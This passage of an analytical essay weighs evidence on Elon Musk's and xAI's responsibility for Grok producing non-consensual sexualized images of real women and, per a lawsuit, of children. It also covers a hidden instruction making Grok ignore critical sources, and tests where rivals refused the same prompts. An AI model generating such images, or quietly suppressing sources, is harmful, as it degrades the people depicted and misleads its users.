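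The same former employee said, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." If that is how people at xAI felt, Musk may not have needed to give an order. Engineers who had heard him complain about refusals would hesitate to propose a filter that caused more. He would then be responsible for the result as the person in charge, even if he never decided that Grok should undress strangers. But the first employee also said that leaders disagreed about features and that their infighting sometimes stalled progress, so staff didn't always know what Musk wanted.

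Ashley St. Clair is the only named witness to Musk instructing xAI's engineers. She told Siddiqui and colleagues that he often showed her messages asking them to make Grok "more 'based,'" adding, "whatever that means." She also said he was "intimately involved" with Grok's programming and outputs, and that he could stop the abuse alone but had refused.

Her account of the messages is more useful than her conclusions, because she says she saw them and xAI could check that against its records. However, she gave no dates, and Musk used "based" to describe Grok's general disregard for disapproval long before the word had anything to do with sex. She is also in a custody dispute with Musk and is suing xAI. The messages themselves would therefore be better evidence than her account, though none of this is reason to assume that she made them up.

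xAI's accounts of two episodes in 2025 count against the idea that Musk controlled every change to Grok. In February, users found an instruction that made Grok ignore sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's chief engineer, blamed a recent hire from OpenAI and said Musk was not involved. xAI also blamed an employee for Grok's remarks about "white genocide" in May. The company had an obvious interest in blaming employees both times. If it was telling the truth, staff could change how Grok handled sensitive subjects without Musk's approval.

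The evidence that Musk was personally involved is stronger for Ani than for the image tools. The Wall Street Journal reported that he directly oversaw her development. CNN, The Verge and St. Clair all say he wanted fewer limits on Grok in general, although the anonymous sources may overlap. Nobody has reported that he gave an order to let Grok undress real people. Salvaggio's essay calls Musk "culpable," but much of its evidence concerns design choices at xAI and does not show which of them he made.

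### What did his posts about the images show?

Musk did not start the bikini trend. Copyleaks told CNN it may have begun with adult performers who had Grok sexualize their own pictures as marketing. Other users almost immediately made similar requests about women who had not consented.

Musk then made the trend much more visible. Someone had used Grok to put a bikini on a well-known picture of the actor Ben Affleck smoking, and Musk asked Grok to replace Affleck's head with his own. He called the result "perfect," according to Masnick and Bode in *Grok stories*. When another user posted a SpaceX rocket in a bikini, Musk replied "Kind hot ngl" (short for "not gonna lie"), The Daily Beast reported.

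Musk's bikini images of himself and a rocket abused no one, but they show that he found the feature funny and was happy to advertise it. Gold reports that he also reposted a bikini image of Bill Gates, with whom he has feuded for years. There is no sign that Gates agreed to the image, so the repost makes it harder to argue that Musk approved only of people altering their own pictures.

On January 3 Musk warned users about illegal content. He did not mention pictures that were legal but humiliating, either then or in his later description of Grok's rules. The posts are fairly good evidence of where he thought the limit should be, but much weaker evidence of who released the edit button the week before.

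### Did he do it to gain users?

Musk came closest to giving this reason himself in August 2025, when he wrote that a "spicy mode" had helped earlier technologies, such as VHS, to succeed. Unlike his complaints about censorship, the post connects sexual content with a product's adoption, and it doesn't rely on an anonymous source. However, he posted it around the time Grok Imagine came out, so he may have been defending a decision he had originally made for other reasons. He may also have been partly joking, as he often jokes about sex.

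Musk's fondness for "user active seconds" supports the claim for companions, which xAI designed to keep people talking, but the measure explains the image edits much less well. If a user spends 15 seconds asking Grok to put someone in a bikini, a 25-minute chat with Ani adds as much time as 100 such requests. A company that cared only about seconds of conversation would have had little reason to add an edit button.

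Downloads, app store rankings and activity on X are more plausible motives for the image tools, because a picture that spreads in public can attract people who would never have a long conversation with Grok. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a general push to make Grok popular, so their account doesn't depend on the metric explaining every feature. But they report no meeting in which anyone argued for the edit button on those grounds.

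As criticism mounted during the scandal, Musk posted repeatedly about Grok's new model and rising usage. When Grok reached number one in several countries, he credited its "up-to-the-second information," not its pictures. He was clearly following Grok's growth, and he celebrated it at a time when most executives would have talked about the victims, but that doesn't necessarily mean he planned what caused it.

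In March 2026, Paris prosecutors told the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, that the controversy "may have been deliberately orchestrated" to raise the value of X and xAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the prosecutors linked this to the stock market listing planned for June.

The dates make a deliberate scandal unlikely. xAI began changing its training in the spring of 2025, and users were already undressing women with Grok that May, more than a year before the listing. By the time SpaceX sold its shares, Grok's January gains had faded, and the company had to list its sexual modes among the risks to investors. It is more plausible that the attention helped xAI's sale to SpaceX. SpaceX bought xAI for $250 billion on February 2, just after a month of record attention, and good growth figures would have helped justify that price,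 but nobody has shown that they affected it.

The evidence for a user-growth motive is fairly good for the companions and moderate for spicy mode. For the public editing of strangers' photographs, that motive is mostly inferred from Musk's general priorities.

### What did he know about the risks?

On January 3, Musk threatened consequences for people who used Grok to make illegal pictures, so he knew by then that some people might be doing so. xAI introduced its first technical limits five days later.

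It is less certain what he knew before then. A source at X told Gold that staff had consistently raised concerns with him about inappropriate content from Grok. That account is more direct than anything in the Post's article, where X's safety teams warned only "management." But "inappropriate" is broad, and could have referred to Grok's praise for Hitler the previous summer. The source did not say anyone had told Musk that Grok might sexualize children.

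New Mexico makes that accusation in a lawsuit that Attorney General Raúl Torrez filed on December 1, 2026, against Musk personally and his companies. *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026) reports the state's allegation that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned xAI and Musk that Grok was prone to making sexual images of this kind, sometimes without being asked. The state also alleges that management dismissed or ignored them. *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (MadRobot, 2026) quotes the state's claim that Grok made "dozens" of sexualized images of New Mexicans, including children.

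The suit makes the question more important, since New Mexico wants $5,000 for each willful violation of its consumer protection law, but it offers little evidence so far. The state has not proved its allegations in court and may have drawn some of them from the same press reports that Virginia and Oregon used. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, also said that Musk "knowingly added a perverse feature to his platform," according to IBTimes UK. Ahmed is a longtime opponent of Musk, who has sued his group, and his statement includes no evidence of what Musk had read or heard.

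404 Media had exposed the undressing requests in May 2025, and the June post with 27 million views appeared on the network Musk owned and used constantly. It would be surprising if nobody had mentioned either to him. Even if nobody had, a prudent owner would have asked about the danger before December. This is a strong argument that he should have known, and a moderate one that he knew people were using Grok to undress adults in images. The evidence that he had received a specific warning about children before the scandal is weak.

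### Did he simply see safety as censorship?

Musk has complained about "woke" AI since before Grok existed. xAI had fewer guardrails from the start, including on subjects other than sex, as one would expect if he opposed them on principle. When Grok's permissive image tool came out in 2024, Google had recently paused Gemini's pictures of people after its attempts at diversity produced historical errors, such as Black founding fathers of the United States. Fortune wrote that Musk's fans welcomed Grok as the "anti-woke" alternative. The sources who spoke to CNN and The Verge also described Musk as thinking in terms of censorship, and neither said that he objected to guardrails because they left xAI with fewer users.

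The belief that adults should be free to talk about sex with a chatbot explains the relaxed limits at least as well as engagement does, because either motive would lead a company to refuse less. But it cannot explain Ani's possessiveness, the streaks or the push notifications. Someone with that belief has no reason to make the chatbot jealous when a user mentions a friend. Those features are therefore better evidence of an engagement motive than the relaxed limits are.

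Musk's dislike of limits was also selective. According to Devin Kim's lawsuit, he wanted Grok to reject ideas he considered "woke," which is itself a limit. This suggests his complaints were partly about whose values Grok reflected, though it doesn't make them insincere.

### Was xAI in too much of a hurry?

Both of The Verge's sources described xAI as stuck trying to catch up with its rivals. One said engineers immediately "push to prod," meaning they release changes straight to users, and that for a long time no human reviewed those changes. The Verge's *Under Musk, the Grok disaster was inevitable* traces the hurry to 2023, when xAI released the first Grok after only two months of training. It attributes Grok's origin to Musk's fear of missing out on AI and his campaign against "wokeness."

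Musk was still impatient in August 2026. He reportedly told the staff of Cursor, the coding company SpaceX had just bought, that xAI had "fallen behind" and that he wasn't used to losing. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes a report of these remarks by The Information, which relied on five anonymous insiders. The remarks concerned coding and came a year after Ani's release, so they are only indirect evidence about the earlier decisions. But they suggest that being behind bothered him for reasons beyond revenue.

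Haste explains the edit button well, since a rushed team could easily add an image editor to X without considering that the owner of a photograph might object. It is a poor explanation for the companions and spicy mode, because people had to write Ani's character, prepare the sexual training material and advertise the result. Nor does it explain why months of public complaints did not lead to a lasting fix. Because much of the race with ChatGPT was for users, hurrying to catch up and wanting more engagement may have been the same motive.

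### Or did nobody pay attention?

xAI had very few safety staff, and X's employees could not work out whom to contact there. A company like that can release something harmful without anyone weighing the risk.

Musk rejected former employees' criticism that xAI had let its safety team go, replying that safety is everyone's job, a line MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026) used as its headline. The principle is respectable in engineering, because a separate safety department can become an excuse for everyone else to ignore problems. But it works only if somebody can stop a release when a colleague finds a problem, and nobody has publicly identified a person who had that authority at xAI in December 2025. According to The Decoder, Musk also attributed the departures to a reorganization meant to help the company execute faster, which does not address the concern that it was moving too fast.

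Neglect can explain the missing safeguards on photo edits and the lost warnings, but it doesn't fit well with CNN's account of the meeting. If Musk called staff together and complained about the restrictions on Grok Imagine, he was paying attention to them. He may have noticed the harmless requests that Grok refused and overlooked the harmful ones it accepted. He would then have been careless about the victims but still involved in the decision.

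### Were other AI companies doing the same?

Other companies were also relaxing their rules on sexual conversation. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from that December, as part of treating "adult users like adults." OpenAI postponed the feature and in March 2026 put it on hold with no release date. xAI had released Ani and spicy mode months before Altman's announcement, so it was not following OpenAI's lead.

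Meta's internal rules for chatbots, which became public in August 2025, allowed romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after a reporter asked about them. This was arguably worse than anything xAI had written down about minors, and it shows that a much larger company with far more staff to review its policies could also approve a terrible rule.

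The same Meta document was stricter about pictures of real people. It told the company's AI to refuse requests for nude images of Taylor Swift. If a user asked for a picture of her topless, covering her breasts with her hands, it suggested showing her holding an enormous fish instead. Meta's rules treated fictional romance and sexual images of real women as separate problems. The same month, xAI released a tool that produced topless videos of Swift without being asked to.

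People had also used ChatGPT and Gemini to edit photos to put women in bikinis, and Gold noted that researchers had found AI videos on OpenAI's Sora app and on TikTok of what appeared to be minors in sexualized clothing or positions. Business Insider described xAI as one of many companies still working out how to eliminate AI-made CSAM. But in Reuters' January 2026 test, ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all refused the prompts that Grok usually accepted. In a later comparison that WIRED reported in June, rivals again blocked the problematic requests, except for one that Gemini accepted, making an image of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand.

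Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn told CNN that the January images made xAI look more like the operators of deepfake nude sites than like OpenAI or Meta. The comparison is fair for Grok's treatment of real people's photographs, but it would be too harsh for its companions, since several companies were testing how much sexual or romantic conversation the public would accept. That industry-wide trend explains part of what xAI did in the summer of 2025 and very little of what happened in January.

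### Which explanations fit together?

Several of these explanations could be true together, and they probably apply to different products. Musk could have disliked limits on principle and also expected a less limited Grok to attract users. His dislike of limits would have made it easier to loosen them for growth, because he would have seen little harm in doing so. xAI, in a hurry, would then have released image editing with few checks, and its tiny safety staff would have been unable to stop it. Ani fits best with a push for engagement, while the edit button could have come from any mixture of growth, haste and neglect.

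Some of the explanations conflict. If xAI carefully weighed the harm to women against the value of new users and chose the users, the failure was not neglect. If Musk did not hear about the undressing until January, he could not have knowingly accepted it in exchange for growth, although he could still have created the conditions for it.

Records inside the company could separate these possibilities.

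| Record | What would point to engagement | What would point elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The group chat before each release | Musk approves a sexual feature because it will attract or keep users | He complains about censorship, or nobody discusses the feature |
| Notes from the Grok Imagine meeting | He objects that refusals drive people away | He objects to refusals on principle |
| Tests of strict and loose filters | Managers compare usage and choose the loose filter for its numbers | Nobody ran such a test |
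| Instructions to Ani's writers | A target for time spent | A request for a character Musk would like |
| Replies to safety warnings | A manager puts growth ahead of the risk | Nobody read the warning or passed it on |

Former employees could fill some of the gaps. Vincent Stark, Norman Mu and Alex Chen held the most relevant jobs until December 2025, and none has publicly explained why they left. In November 2026 the company laid off around 60 people who had worked on Grok Imagine, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Some of them may know which restrictions Musk complained about and what happened to those restrictions afterward.

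French investigators may already have some of the documents from their February search of X's offices. Musk failed to appear for questioning on April 20, and in May the Paris prosecutor opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported that the prosecutor had asked the judges to place Musk, Linda Yaccarino and three of the companies under formal investigation. If they did not appear before the judges, the judges could issue a warrant that would place them under formal investigation anyway.

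New Mexico has requested a jury trial, and if its case goes ahead, its lawyers could question Musk under oath. Asking whether he ordered Grok to undress people might not reveal much, because he could truthfully say no even if he had pressed his staff to remove the restrictions that would have prevented it. It would be more useful to ask which restrictions on Grok Imagine made him unhappy in that meeting, and what he wanted users to be able to do once they were gone.
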